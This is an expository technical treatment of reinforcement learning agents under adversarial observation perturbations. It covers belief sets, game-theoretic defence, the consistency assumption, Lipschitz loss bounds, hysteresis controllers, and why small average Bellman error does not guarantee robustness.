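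In the three-state ring, a little memory helps against every adversary, provided that the agent also sees its rewards and the adversary cannot alter them. The agent stays where it is on the first step. If it earns 0, it must be in state 1, so it moves once and then stays there. This earns 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two, whatever the adversary shows. Still, no policy is best from every state, because an agent that moved first would earn 100 from state 1 but lose its first reward from states 2 and 3. This conflict now reduces the return by one reward, whereas the memoryless agent lost a large part of its return.

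An agent that cannot see its rewards can still narrow down the true state from its observations. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) have the agent keep a set of possible true states. The set starts as all states within the perturbation radius of the first observation. After each action, the agent works out every state it could have reached from the set, then discards those outside that radius of the new observation.

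A robot is in a corridor of numbered cells, and its position readings can be wrong by one cell. If it reads 5, it is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It then moves one cell to the right, so it is in 5, 6 or 7. If the next reading is 8, the robot must be in 7, 8 or 9, and only 7 fits both the move and the reading. A careful adversary would show 6 instead, which rules out nothing. The set of cells that fit all the readings and moves so far always contains the true cell, as long as the adversary respects the one-cell limit and the robot knows how its moves work.

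Sun and Zheng's agent does not know how the adversary chooses what it observes, so it can't assign a probability to each state, as an ordinary belief in a partially observable problem does. It can instead pick the action whose worst outcome over the set of possible states is least bad. Computing the exact set is impractical for high-dimensional observations, so their larger experiments approximate it with a neural network.

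A network with memory does not necessarily learn to use it this way. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO policies with policies built on an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Under the strongest of six attacks, the LSTM raised the return on Ant from −872 to −513 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from −660 to −886. When both kinds of policy were trained against a learned adversary, the LSTM did better on all four robots. On Walker2d, for example, its return was 3,219, compared with 2,213 for the ordinary policy.

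### Attack and defence as a game

An agent that adapts to one adversary becomes vulnerable to a different attack. The heater's controller, having learned to reverse its readings, fails as soon as the adversary stops swapping them. McMahan and colleagues therefore model defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent first commits to a policy and the attacker then responds with the best attack on it. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected return after that response. This return is averaged over a given distribution of starting states, so the policy does not have to be best from every state.

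If the attacker only wants to minimise the agent's return, the solution is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The agent sees only observations that may be false, so its best strategy generally depends on the history. The attacker's best response must then depend on the history too. The SA-MDP of 2020 doesn't allow such an attacker, because its adversary always shows the same observation in the same state.

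*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) studies a related class of games with uncertain probabilities and finds that modelling choices which are irrelevant under full observation matter under partial observation. It proves results on the existence of equilibria but leaves the infinite-horizon case to future work. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) considers an adversary that must choose one distortion of the observation probabilities and keep it. It looks for the largest distortion that a policy with a fixed, finite memory can tolerate before it loses more than a set amount of value.

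Defence is also much harder to compute than attack. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case in polynomial time. The problem is still hard when both sides use only memoryless strategies. The difficulty comes from the false observations. If the agent sees the true state and a purely hostile attacker can change only states, actions or rewards, an algorithm can find an optimal memoryless defence in polynomial time.

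Some problems are still easy. In one of McMahan and colleagues' examples, an agent has 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid with patches of lava, and the attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored corners. The ordinary optimal policy earns 3 without an attack, but its path runs through one corner, where false observations lead it into the lava and reduce its return to −100. The defended policy takes an equally short path that passes between the two corners. It earns 3 under any attack because it never enters a cell where the attacker can deceive it.

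## Is the exactly optimal policy robust?

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that if an adversary can only make an agent mistake a state for one with the same best action, the optimal robust policy is the greedy policy for Q*. Under that condition, the agent can be robust without giving up any of the return it would get with no adversary.

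### The claim and its proof

Li and colleagues define the intrinsic state neighbourhood, B*(s), as the observations in the adversary's permitted set B(s) for which Q* has the same best action as in the true state s, or the same set of best actions if several tie. In their 2024 paper, they assume that B*(s) equals B(s) in every state, which they call the consistency assumption of policy. In a longer version from 2025, they drop this assumption and instead restrict the adversary to B*(s), which gives the intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP). In the three-state ring, the restricted adversary could still show state 3 in place of state 2, because staying is best in both, but it could no longer disguise state 1.

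The proof has two steps. First, given the false observation, the greedy policy for Q* takes the same action as it would given s, or one that is equally good in s. Its return from every state s is therefore still the optimal value V*(s). Second, no policy can do better, because an attacked policy still acts in the ordinary decision process, where V*(s) is the highest return available from s. The greedy policy is therefore the best policy from every state.

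Li and colleagues give a longer argument. They write a version of the Bellman equation in which the adversary picks the observation at the next state, and show that Q* solves it. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side may not always bring two guesses closer together, so the convergence argument used for the heater's table does not apply here.

Either way, the assumption contains most of the conclusion, because it rules out every attack that could make an optimal agent choose a worse action. The result matters in practice only if the excluded attacks are rare or harmless.

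It also concerns the exact optimum, which training may not reach. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, repeat the claim that robustness and optimality are aligned "in most practical tasks". They then report that agents trained against the strongest adversary had natural returns 32% to 72% below those of ordinary agents on the four simulated robots.

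### How rare are the excluded states?

A state is excluded if some observation within ε of it has a different best action. Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper shows that every excluded state is within ε of a tie between actions or a jump in Q*. If "left" is the best action in the true state but not at the observation, it must stop being best somewhere on the straight line between them. If Q* changes continuously along that line, another action must have the same value as "left" where the change happens, which is a tie. The best action can change without a tie only if Q* jumps.

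From this, Li and colleagues conclude that the excluded states have a volume of around O(ε^d) in a state space with d dimensions. They say the difference between the ISA-MDP and the general SA-MDP is negligible in complex environments. However, the corollary behind this rate assumes that Q* is continuous and that ties occur at only finitely many points. The excluded states then fit into small balls around these points, each with a volume proportional to ε^d.

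Where the best action is "left" in one region of states and "right" in the next, the two actions tie along the border between them. If the state space has d dimensions, this border has d − 1, so it is a surface when d = 3. The volume within ε of the border is about 2ε times its area, which is far more than ε^d when ε is small and d is large. The table compares the two cases for a cube with sides of length 1 and ε = 0.05, where each component of the observation can be wrong by up to ε.

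| Dimensions | Excluded share, one tie at the centre | Excluded share, ties on a flat surface across the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 10% |

If Q* is continuous on a cube with two or more dimensions and there are only finitely many ties, one action is best everywhere, so the agent doesn't need observations. This is because a path that avoids every tie can connect any two other states, and the best action cannot change along the path without a tie. The ε^d rate is correct in one dimension, where a border is a single point, but in higher dimensions it holds only for these trivial problems.

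Jumps in Q* raise the same difficulty. The theorem excludes every state within ε of a point where Q* jumps. Li and colleagues note that the jump points themselves usually have zero volume, but if they form a surface, the excluded states form a layer about 2ε thick.

Actions can also tie across whole regions of the state space. In the car example, the two steering actions tie in two of the three positions. In Pong, all moves are probably equally good at many moments when the ball is far away. Theorem 2 still holds in these problems, but a bound that counts every tie is too loose to be useful.

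With many inputs, the excluded share can approach 100%. In the earlier linear example with 28,224 pixels, errors of 1/255 could move the action gap by 1.1. Suppose Q* itself had this form, with a tie when every pixel is mid-grey. When the pixels are chosen at random, the gap is typically about 0.5 in either direction, so an adversary could change the best action in about 98% of such pictures.

Game screens look nothing like random pictures, so we can learn little about games from volume in pixel space. Li and colleagues give better evidence for the consistency assumption by showing frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner before and after an attack. The ball and the traffic stay in the same places, so the same move is still best. The assumption is convincing for games of this kind because an error of one brightness step cannot change where the ball appears.

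The assumption that a small observation error leaves the best action unchanged is less convincing when the observation consists of measured positions and speeds. A slightly wrong reading then describes another state that the robot could really be in, and that state may need a different action. The theory also assumes a finite set of actions. A robot that can apply any torque usually has a slightly different best action in every slightly different state, so requiring identical best actions would exclude nearly all errors, including harmless ones.

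### A bound that does not need rarity

Excluded states do little damage if a wrong action there costs little. Suppose Q* is L-Lipschitz in the state, which means that moving the state by a distance x changes the Q-value of any action by at most Lx. Let s be the true state and ŝ an observation at most ε away. Let a be the best action in s, and â the action that the policy takes because it is best in ŝ. Then

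Q*(s,â) ≥ Q*(ŝ,â) − Lε ≥ Q*(ŝ,a) − Lε ≥ Q*(s,a) − 2Lε

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz condition, and the middle step holds because â is the best action in ŝ. The shortfall is therefore at most 2Lε at each step. Since the discounted shortfalls along the attacked path add up to the total loss, an adversary can reduce the return by at most

2Lε/(1−γ)

With L = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, each wrong action loses at most 0.1, and the total loss is at most 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a policy with a natural return of 90 still gets at least 80. This bound holds even when the action changes, and for any number of actions. Zhang and colleagues' bound gave no useful limit for a deterministic policy whose action changes.

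A longer horizon weakens the guarantee. With γ at 0.999, the same 0.1 per step adds up to 100. That is still a tenth of the highest possible return if the agent can earn 1 at every step. But if the only reward is a single 1 for reaching a target, no policy can lose more than 1, so both bounds are useless.

L also tends to grow with the horizon, because a small difference in the state can affect all later rewards. For smooth environments, Li and colleagues derive L = L_r + γL_P M/(1−γ), where M is the size of the largest reward, and L_r and L_P limit how fast the rewards and the next-state probabilities change with the state. If L_r, L_P and M are all 1 and γ is 0.99, L is 100 and the loss bound is 1,000, ten times the highest possible return.

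This formula also requires some randomness in the environment. In a deterministic environment, two nearby states usually lead to different next states. The next-state probabilities then differ completely, however close the starting states are, so no finite L_P exists. Q* may still be smooth for other reasons, but this formula can't be used to prove it.

If Q* is discontinuous, no value of L works. Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop in front of a wall, so a crash is unavoidable if it starts braking any closer. If the car is at 20 metres but its sensor shows 20.5, it keeps going, and that one action incurs the full penalty for a crash.

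Even when L is moderate, the agent loses the full amount only if it meets a costly near-tie at every step. The loss therefore depends on how much of the attacked agent's visitation distribution lies near ties. Theorem 2 concerns the volume of the near-tie region, which can differ greatly from how often the agent visits it.

### Paths that run along a tie

Suppose the thermostat's 19 °C threshold is optimal, with readings off by up to 0.5 °C as before. The excluded states run from 18.5 to 19.5 °C, which is only 5% of the range from 10 to 30 °C. But a working thermostat keeps the room near 19 °C, so the room is in that band nearly all the time. The resulting error in room temperature is small in this example, about half a degree either way.

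A sharper example from control theory is the double integrator, a cart on a frictionless track that must come to rest at a target as quickly as possible. The controller can set the acceleration anywhere between −1 and 1. The fastest plan is to accelerate fully towards the target and then brake fully. If x is the position relative to the target and v is the velocity, the border between the two actions is the switching curve x = −v|v|/2.

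From rest at x = −1, the cart accelerates for one second and reaches x = −0.5 with v = 1. This point is on the curve, because 1²/2 = 0.5. The cart then brakes for one second, following the curve exactly to the target. It therefore spends half of its trip on the curve, even though the curve has no area. During that half, a tiny error in the position reading can make full acceleration look correct.

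If the readings always place the cart 0.01 further back than it is, the cart brakes a little late and stops 0.01 beyond the target. The shortest trip from rest at a distance D takes 2√D seconds, so correcting this overshoot would take another 0.2 seconds, a tenth of the time of the original trip. The Lipschitz bound does not apply, because the square root makes the remaining time change faster than any fixed multiple of the distance close to the target.

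The loss still shrinks as the error shrinks. *Quasi-optimal robust stabilization of control systems* looks at minimum-time problems more generally, for controllers that reach the target from any starting point in a bounded region, despite small measurement errors, within the shortest possible time plus a chosen margin. The permitted error depends on the margin and the region. These controllers have a form of memory because they store a discrete variable as well as reading the current state.

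### Ties that hold the agent in place

The cart's optimal path leads to the tie. In other problems, an agent with correct observations would leave the tie at once, but observation errors can keep it there. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) trained PPO to move a point around a circle to a target. The reward depended only on the distance to the target, so the best direction was clockwise on the upper half and anticlockwise on the lower half, with a tie directly opposite the target.

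They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured position. Points that started well away from the tie reached the target. A point that started exactly opposite the target was still near its starting position after four seconds, although the whole trip takes only 3.1 seconds at full speed. Whenever the point moved slightly to one side, the noise could put its measured position on the other side, and the policy would then push it back. Each wrong push moved the point only a short distance, but these pushes kept it near its starting position.

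In their second task, a DQN policy had to steer a vehicle past an obstacle. The vehicle moved forward at a constant speed, and the policy controlled only its sideways movement. With noise of 0.1 in the measured sideways position, the vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but it crashed when it started on the line. The first wrong turns do little harm here too, because the vehicle still has room to turn again. But it keeps moving forward and soon reaches a point where no turn can clear the obstacle.

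These were a few simulated runs from chosen starting points, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it would occur. Better training would not remove it, because the rewards are symmetric and the exactly optimal policy therefore has the same ties. On the circle, no policy without memory can avoid the problem. The agent must move in opposite directions just to either side of the target, so its direction must also change somewhere else on the circle, though a designer can choose where.

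These failures cannot happen in the ISA-MDP, because the adversary is not allowed to show the point on the lower half when it is on the upper half. The optimal policy therefore counts as robust there. The sensor noise in the experiments violated that restriction.

### How hysteresis removes the fault

A household thermostat avoids constant switching by using two thresholds. It might turn the heater on below 18.5 °C, turn it off above 19.5 °C, and leave it as it is in between. This is called hysteresis. The action between the thresholds depends on whether the heater was already on, so the controller needs only one bit of memory.

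de Priester and colleagues build this into learned policies. Their algorithm first trains an ordinary policy and finds the critical points, from which nearby paths lead in opposite directions. It divides the state space there into two parts, then extends each part past the division so that they overlap. To decide how far to extend them, it runs the motion backwards from the critical points for a set time, which is half a second on the circle.

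The algorithm then trains a separate policy on each part, starting from the original policy. On the circle, one policy always moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A stored variable records which policy is in control and changes only when the observed state leaves that policy's part.

If angles are measured anticlockwise from the target, the tie is at π and the two parts overlap from 0.87π to 1.13π. A point at π under the clockwise policy keeps moving clockwise even if a wrong reading puts it on the other side of the tie. It would switch to the other policy only if a reading exceeded 1.13π, about 0.4 radians away, or four times the noise.

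De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the magnitude of the noise, which is not quite enough against an adversary. If each reading can be off by 0.1 in either direction, two readings of the same position can differ by 0.2, so an adversary could still switch the policies back and forth if the overlap were narrower than 0.2. The overlap on the circle is about 0.8 radians, which is ample. In the obstacle task, their test runs show only that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide.

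They tested hysteresis on both tasks from five starting points, with each of the two policies initially in control, and ran the original policies under the same noise for comparison. The original policies still got stuck on the circle and crashed into the obstacle. With hysteresis, the point reached the target and the vehicle passed the obstacle from every start.

Hysteresis slightly lowers natural return because the agent sometimes takes the longer route. A point that starts at 1.1π with the clockwise policy in control takes about 3.5 seconds at full speed, while the shorter direction would take 2.8. This policy is no longer optimal with correct observations, but small errors cannot trap the agent.

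de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *MultiHyRL*, extended the method to a simulated vehicle that sees a small overhead image of its surroundings and has to pass several obstacles. Their ordinary PPO policy failed even without noise when the vehicle approached an obstacle head-on. The network's output changes continuously with its input, so somewhere between steering left and steering right it must steer straight ahead. With noise of 0.1 in the measured position, the vehicle also got stuck in front of obstacles.

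They argue that training against attacks cannot fix this as long as the policy has no memory. Their controller stores two variables, one for the policy in control and one for the obstacle it is avoiding, and it got past obstacles in simulations where PPO failed. It assumes that the obstacles are far enough apart for the vehicle to see only one at a time.

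## If the Bellman equation nearly holds, does it matter how the error is measured?

Training always stops with some Bellman error left, so an agent acts on an approximation of Q*. Li and colleagues show that this approximation can be almost exact on average and still let an adversary cause a wrong action in nearly every state. Limiting the largest error prevents this in their example, but in other problems it helps only where the action gap is large enough.

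### Right on 99% of states, open to attack on all of them

The proof uses a line of states from −1 to 1. At position s, one action steps left and earns −ks, and the other steps right and earns ks, where k is a positive constant. An agent that would step past an end stops there. To the right of zero, stepping right earns a positive reward and leads to larger ones, so it is the best action. To the left of zero, stepping left is best, and at zero the two actions tie.

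Suppose k is 1, the step length is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. An agent that has reached either end earns 1 at every step, so the optimal value is 100 at the ends. It falls to about 95 at s = 0. The action gap is between 2.0 and 2.1 wherever s is at least 0.1 from zero, and it shrinks to zero at s = 0.

Suppose we alter the exact Q* by swapping the values of the two actions in 20 intervals, each 0.001 wide, centred at −0.95, −0.85 and so on up to 0.95. The greedy policy for the altered Q-function steps the wrong way inside these intervals, which make up 1% of the line. But the centres are 0.1 apart, so every state is within 0.05 of one. An adversary with a perturbation radius ε of 0.05 can therefore always show the agent a position inside a swapped interval on the agent's side of zero. This makes the agent step the wrong way from every state except zero, where neither action is wrong.

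Suppose the agent starts at 0.5. With correct observations, it moves to the right-hand end without entering a swapped interval and earns the optimal return of 98.5. Under attack, it moves back to the middle and stays near it, losing a little reward every second step, for a return of −6.2. The greedy policy for the exact Q* earns 98.5 from this start with or without the attack, because an observation error of 0.05 can change its action only when the agent is within 0.05 of zero.

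The altered Q-function also nearly satisfies the Bellman equation. The right-hand side of the equation uses only the larger of the two values at the next state, and a swap does not change which number is larger. The right-hand side therefore still equals Q* everywhere. Outside the intervals the Bellman error is zero, and inside them its size is the action gap. Narrower intervals reduce the average further without making the attack any harder:

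| Width of each interval | Share of states with a wrong greedy action | Mean Bellman error | Root mean square | Largest Bellman error | States open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.1 | All but zero |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 2.1 | All but zero |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0001% | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 2.1 | All but zero |

Only the largest error is the same in every row. Natural return would not reveal the problem either, since in the first row the agent earns exactly the optimal return from 99% of starting positions.

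Treating the Bellman error as a change in reward also shows why the average is a poor guide. If we add the Bellman error at each state and action to the reward there, the learned Q-function solves the Bellman equation for the new rewards exactly. So if the largest Bellman error is 0.01, the policy is optimal for a problem in which no reward has changed by more than 0.01. A mean Bellman error of 0.02 allows rewards to change by 2 for actions in a few states, and an adversary can make the agent act as if it were always in one of those states.

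### What Theorem 10 does and does not prove

Li and colleagues lower the better action's Q-value in the intervals instead of swapping the two values. By adjusting the depth and width of these dips, they cover every Lp norm with finite p. (The Lp norm raises each error to the power p, integrates, and takes the p-th root, so a larger p gives large errors more weight.) Theorem 10 has two parts, both about the value error:

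- For any finite p, any ε and any limit δ > 0, there is a Q-function whose value error in the Lp norm is at most δ. Its greedy policy is wrong only on a set of states whose length shrinks with δ, yet an adversary can cause a wrong action in essentially every state.
- If the largest value error is at most a sufficiently small δ, the greedy policy is wrong on a length of at most 2δ/k, and the states open to attack have a length of at most 2ε + 2δ/k.

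The second part follows from the action gap, which is more than 2k|s| at position s. If each Q-value is off by at most δ, their order can change only where the gap is at most 2δ, and those positions are all within δ/k of zero. The adversary can extend this interval by ε on each side. With k = 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, at most 6% of the line is vulnerable to attack, compared with 5% for the exact Q*.

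In the first part, the bad Q-function depends on the adversary's radius ε, which is chosen first. If ε falls from 0.05 to 0.01 while the 20 intervals stay where they are, only about 22% of the line is open to attack. A new Q-function with more intervals would bring the share back to 100%.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues call the worst-case error "necessary" for robustness. The theorem supports the weaker claim that a small average error is not sufficient. Adding 100 to every value of Q* makes the largest value error 100 but leaves the greedy policy unchanged, so it is exactly as robust as before. A small worst-case error is also not always sufficient. If the action gap were 0.001 everywhere, a value error of 0.01 could reverse every action.

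The regions where the policy is wrong don't have to be needle-thin if the state has many dimensions, which makes the example less contrived. On a line, intervals half as wide as their spacing would make the policy wrong in half of all states, which anyone would notice. With more dimensions, suppose the adversary can change every component of the observation by up to ε, and the policy is wrong in cubes on a regular grid with spacing 2ε. Some cube is then always within reach. If each cube's side is half the spacing, the cubes fill 1/2 of the space in one dimension, about 0.1% in ten and about a millionth in twenty. In ten or twenty dimensions, such a policy would look almost perfect when tested on randomly chosen states.

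### From Bellman error to value error

Theorem 10 limits the value error, but during training we can estimate only the Bellman error. Li and colleagues therefore ask when a small Bellman error guarantees a small value error. They call the Bellman equation (Lq, Lp)-stable if there is a constant C such that, whenever the Bellman error in the Lq norm is small enough, the value error in the Lp norm is less than C times that Bellman error. A robustness guarantee like Theorem 10 needs p = ∞, so the remaining question is which values of q make the equation (Lq, L∞)-stable.

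Theorem 13 gives a positive and a negative answer. The positive half holds for any decision process that meets three conditions:

- q is at least as large as p.
- γ × C(p) is less than 1. C(p) measures how concentrated the next-state probabilities are. It is the L norm, with exponent p/(p−1), of the probability density of the next state, for the state and action where this norm is largest.
- p is at least log(|A| × m(S)) / log(1/(γC(p))), where |A| is the number of actions and m(S) the volume of the state space.

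At p = ∞, the density's norm is its total probability, which is 1, so the third condition is satisfied. The worst-case Bellman error therefore controls the worst-case value error for every γ below 1.

For finite p, the conditions are hard to meet. Suppose the state space is a line of length 2, there are two actions, and the next state is equally likely to fall anywhere in a stretch of length 0.1. Then C(p) is 10^(1/p), and with γ at 0.99 the conditions require p to be above about 367. A norm that raises every error to the 367th power is already close to the maximum. At p = 1, the ordinary average, the conditions can hold only if γ is below one half. If each action leads to one exact next state, as in the line example, there is no density and no finite p qualifies. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the value error may still be small where they fail.

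The negative half of the result is that there is a decision process in which the equation is not (Lq, Lp)-stable for any q smaller than p. Since p can be ∞, no Lq average of the Bellman error with finite q, however heavily it weights large errors, can bound the largest value error in that process.

The proof uses another example in which an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.1. It raises one action's value by a fixed height over a short interval, with sloping sides to keep the Q-function continuous. The Bellman equation then fails on the interval and in the two places one step away from it. If the height is 1 and the interval is 0.001 wide, the largest value error is 1, while the mean Bellman error over both actions is below 0.001. As the interval shrinks, the mean Bellman error approaches zero, but the largest value error stays at 1.

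### How large an action gap is enough

We can derive the worst-case bound in a few lines. Let δ be the largest Bellman error and D the largest value error, and write TQ for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation applied to Q. At any state and action,

|Q − Q*| ≤ |Q − TQ| + |TQ − Q*| ≤ δ + γD

The last step uses the fact that TQ* = Q*, and that applying the right-hand side multiplies the largest distance between two Q-functions by at most γ. The heater's table converged for the same reason. Since the inequality holds everywhere, it holds where the value error is largest, so D ≤ δ + γD and therefore

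D ≤ δ/(1−γ)

In the heater example with one wrong entry, the largest Bellman error was 0.25 and γ was 0.5, so the bound on the value error was 0.5, while the actual error was 0.3. The bound is exact when every value is too high by the same amount.

An agent that receives a false observation ŝ takes the greedy action for ŝ. This action is correct in the true state s if two conditions hold:

- The best action in ŝ is also the best action in s.
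- The action gap of Q* in ŝ is greater than 2δ/(1−γ).

The factor of 2 appears because the value error must stay below half the gap. The guarantee covers every adversary only if both conditions hold for every observation within the perturbation radius. The second condition can also use the gap in the learned Q-function, which we can compute directly, unlike the gap in Q*. If the learned gap exceeds 2δ/(1−γ), the greedy action must be the best one in ŝ.

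This requirement is demanding. With δ = 0.01, the gap must exceed 2 when γ = 0.99 and 20 when γ = 0.999. In the line example, gaps are just above 2 for observations more than 0.1 from zero, so with ε = 0.05 the guarantee covers states more than 0.15 from zero, or 85% of the line. If δ rises to 0.011, the required gap becomes 2.2, larger than any on the line, so the guarantee covers no states.

The policy does not suddenly fail at that point. At an observation of 0.5, for example, the agent still steps right. A Bellman error of at most 0.011 is equivalent to changing each reward by at most 0.011. After a wrong step to the left, the agent can turn back, which lowers its return by about 2, or carry on to the far end, which lowers it by about 10. Over the few steps of a detour, the reward changes add up to far less than 2. Even if they favour the far end forever, they add up to at most 2.2, far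 less than 10. The bound is pessimistic here because it lets the two actions' values err in opposite directions by the full amount, although both actions lead to nearby states with similar errors.

A worst-case Bellman error is useful even without a large gap, because it limits how much a wrong choice can cost. The greedy action for ŝ is at most 2δ/(1−γ) worse than the best action in ŝ. If Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, mistaking s for ŝ costs at most another 2Lε per step, as it did for the exact Q*. The total loss under attack, measured from the optimal return, is therefore at most

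[2Lε + 2δ/(1−γ)]/(1−γ)

When γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.0001, the Bellman error adds at most 2 to this loss, which is small if the optimal return is close to 100. When δ is 0.01, the limit rises to 200, which is uninformative because rewards between 0 and 1 already keep the loss from exceeding 100.

### Errors at single points

Li and colleagues define the L∞ norm as the smallest bound that holds for almost every state and action, rather than all of them, so errors on any set of zero length, such as isolated points, do not affect it. If we swap the Q-values only at the 20 centres, and not in the intervals around them, the value error in this norm is zero, but an adversary with ε = 0.05 can still show the agent one of those 20 points in every state.

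An error at a single point can also make the values wrong elsewhere. On the line, every step to the right from beyond 0.9 lands exactly on the state 1. Suppose a Q-function would be exact if the reward for staying there were 2 instead of 1. Under the true rewards, its Bellman error is zero everywhere except for the action of staying at that state, so the norm is again zero. But its value there is 200 instead of 100, and its values are also wrong at every state from which the agent can reach that point.

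The guarantees therefore require either a true supremum, which counts every point, or a continuous error. When the error is continuous, a large error at one point means errors almost as large at nearby points, so the two definitions agree. A standard neural network computes a continuous function of its input, so if Q* is also continuous, as it is on this line, the value error is continuous. For the Bellman error to be continuous, the rewards and transitions must also change continuously with the state.

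### Policies trained by gradient

PPO adjusts action probabilities directly, so Li and colleagues treat it separately. They describe its update as a step that brings the policy closer to an improved target policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the current policy visits.

Theorem 20 is the counterpart of the first half of Theorem 10. In its example, the states form a line from −0.5 to 0.5, with one action best on the right half and the other on the left. The target policy prefers the best action everywhere. The learned policy follows it closely except in narrow dips, 2ε apart, where the probability of the best action falls below one half. The average divergence between the policies and the share of states where the learned policy prefers the wrong action can both be as small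 as we like, but every state is within ε of a dip. The same holds if the divergence is raised to any finite power before averaging.

Theorem 21, the positive result, assumes that the divergence multiplied by the state's weight μ(s) in the chosen distribution is at most δ in every state. The learned policy then has the same most probable action as the target wherever the target's most probable action leads the next by more than 2√(2δ/μ(s)) in probability. With δ = 0.001, the lead must exceed about 9 percentage points for a state with weight 1 and about 89 points for a state with weight 0.01, so the guarantee is weak for states that the distribution rarely includes.

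The states open to attack are those within ε of a state where the lead is too small. Li and colleagues give the total length of this set as 2ε plus a term that depends on the length of the small-lead region. Their proof supports a somewhat weaker bound, because each separate stretch of small leads adds its own margin, so three stretches on a line can add 6ε.

The theorem also assumes that the target already ranks the optimal action first in every state. During training, PPO's target is only an improvement on the current policy and may rank a bad action first. The result concerns the most probable action in a finite set, while the PPO agents in the robot experiments choose from a continuous range.

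### Existence and training

Theorems 10 and 20 and the negative half of Theorem 13 show that there exist Q-functions with small average error that are completely vulnerable. They do not show that gradient descent tends to find such functions. Many other Q-functions have the same average error but no regularly spaced wrong patches.

Li and colleagues (2024) suggest that the result helps to explain why ordinary agents are so vulnerable. The undefended Pong agent fits the description, since it won every point with correct observations and lost every point under attack. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, however, because in the linear example with 28,224 pixels, many small changes reversed the action without any narrow region of error.

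Theorems 10 and 13 also measure error over the whole state space, weighting equal volumes equally. DQN's training loss covers only the states the agent visits, and almost none of the possible arrangements of 28,224 pixels ever appear in a game.

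## Is it enough that the Bellman equation holds on the states visited in training?

No, because a Q-function can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly at every state and action that training reaches, and a small observation error can still reverse almost every action. Replacing the average Bellman error with the worst-case Bellman error does not help if the maximum covers only visited states.

### A line with 21 stops

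The example again uses the line from −1 to 1, with steps of 0.1 and k = 1, but now γ is 0.9 and the agent always starts at 0.1. The agent can reach only the 21 positions −1, −0.9 and so on up to 1. Random exploration changes how often it visits each position but cannot take it anywhere else.

The altered Q-function of the previous section swaps the two actions' values in narrow intervals centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on, halfway between the stops. At the stops it equals Q*, and every action taken there leads to another stop. The Bellman error is therefore zero for all 42 state-action pairs that the agent can visit, and so are its mean, root mean square and maximum over those pairs. Further training on them would not change the Q-function, because the loss is already zero.

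An adversary with a perturbation radius of 0.05 can still reverse the action at every stop except zero. With correct observations, the agent steps right until it reaches the end and earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.3 + …, or about 6.51. Under attack, it steps back to zero, then alternates between a neighbouring stop and zero. It loses 0.1 every second step, for a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about −0.53. No adversary can force a lower return, however large its radius. The greedy policy for the exact Q* would still earn 6.51 at this radius.

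The training loss doesn't favour the swapped values either. Between the stops, the network's output depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the optimiser, and a smooth enough curve through the correct values would resist the attack. Suppose the learned values are exact at the stops and change by at most L per unit of distance. An observation error of ε can then lower the best action's value by at most Lε and raise the other's by at most Lε, so the agent still chooses correctly if the action gap at the true state is more than 2Lε. The smallest gap at any stop other than zero is 1.34. With ε = 0.05, any L below 13.4 is enough, and Q* itself changes by less than 7 per unit. But the Bellman equation at the stops does not impose this limit.

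### How much of the state space must training cover?

Li and colleagues address sampling in Theorem 16 of their 2025 paper. They multiply the Bellman error at each state and action by the visitation density d(s,a) before they take the norm, so that rarely visited pairs count for less. The positive half of the theorem repeats the stability conditions of Theorem 13 and adds one more, that the density is at least some constant c > 0 for every state and action. For the worst case, their proof gives

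largest value error ≤ (largest value of d × |Bellman error|) / (c(1−γ))

The negative half of the result is that, in one decision process and for every policy with a bounded density, no weighted average of the Bellman error with finite q controls the largest value error.

The size of c matters a great deal. If the agent on the line starts at a position drawn evenly from the whole line and takes a random action a tenth of the time, half of those random actions are non-greedy, so the non-greedy action has a probability of 0.05 at each step. The first step alone then gives every state-action pair a density of at least 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025, where 0.1 is the weight 1 − γ of the first step and 0.5 is the density of the starting position. The condition therefore holds, and the largest value error is at most 4,000 times the largest weighted Bellman error. This depends on the random starts, because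 with the start fixed at 0.1, the same exploration leaves nearly the whole line unvisited.

Li and colleagues say that practical Q-learning meets the condition because random exploration gives every state-action pair a positive probability of being visited. But this exploration randomises only the action, so it ensures that the agent sometimes tries each action in the states it reaches, but not that it reaches every state. On the line with a fixed start, the agent reaches only 21 of the infinitely many positions.

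Even a density that is positive everywhere may be too small to give a useful bound. Suppose a state has ten components that vary independently, and each has a tenth of its average density near the edges of its range. In a corner, where all ten are near an edge, the density is a ten-billionth of the average, and the theorem divides by this density.

Theorem 69, in the appendix of the same paper, covers the case in which the agent visits only separate points. It gives a decision process in which, for every such policy, no norm of the Bellman error at the visited states controls the value error, not even the maximum norm. The proof uses a line with steps of 0.1 and different rewards from the earlier example. It leaves Q* unchanged at the visited states and their neighbours one step away, and adds a constant to the values of both actions everywhere else. The Bellman error at the visited states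 stays at zero however large the constant is.

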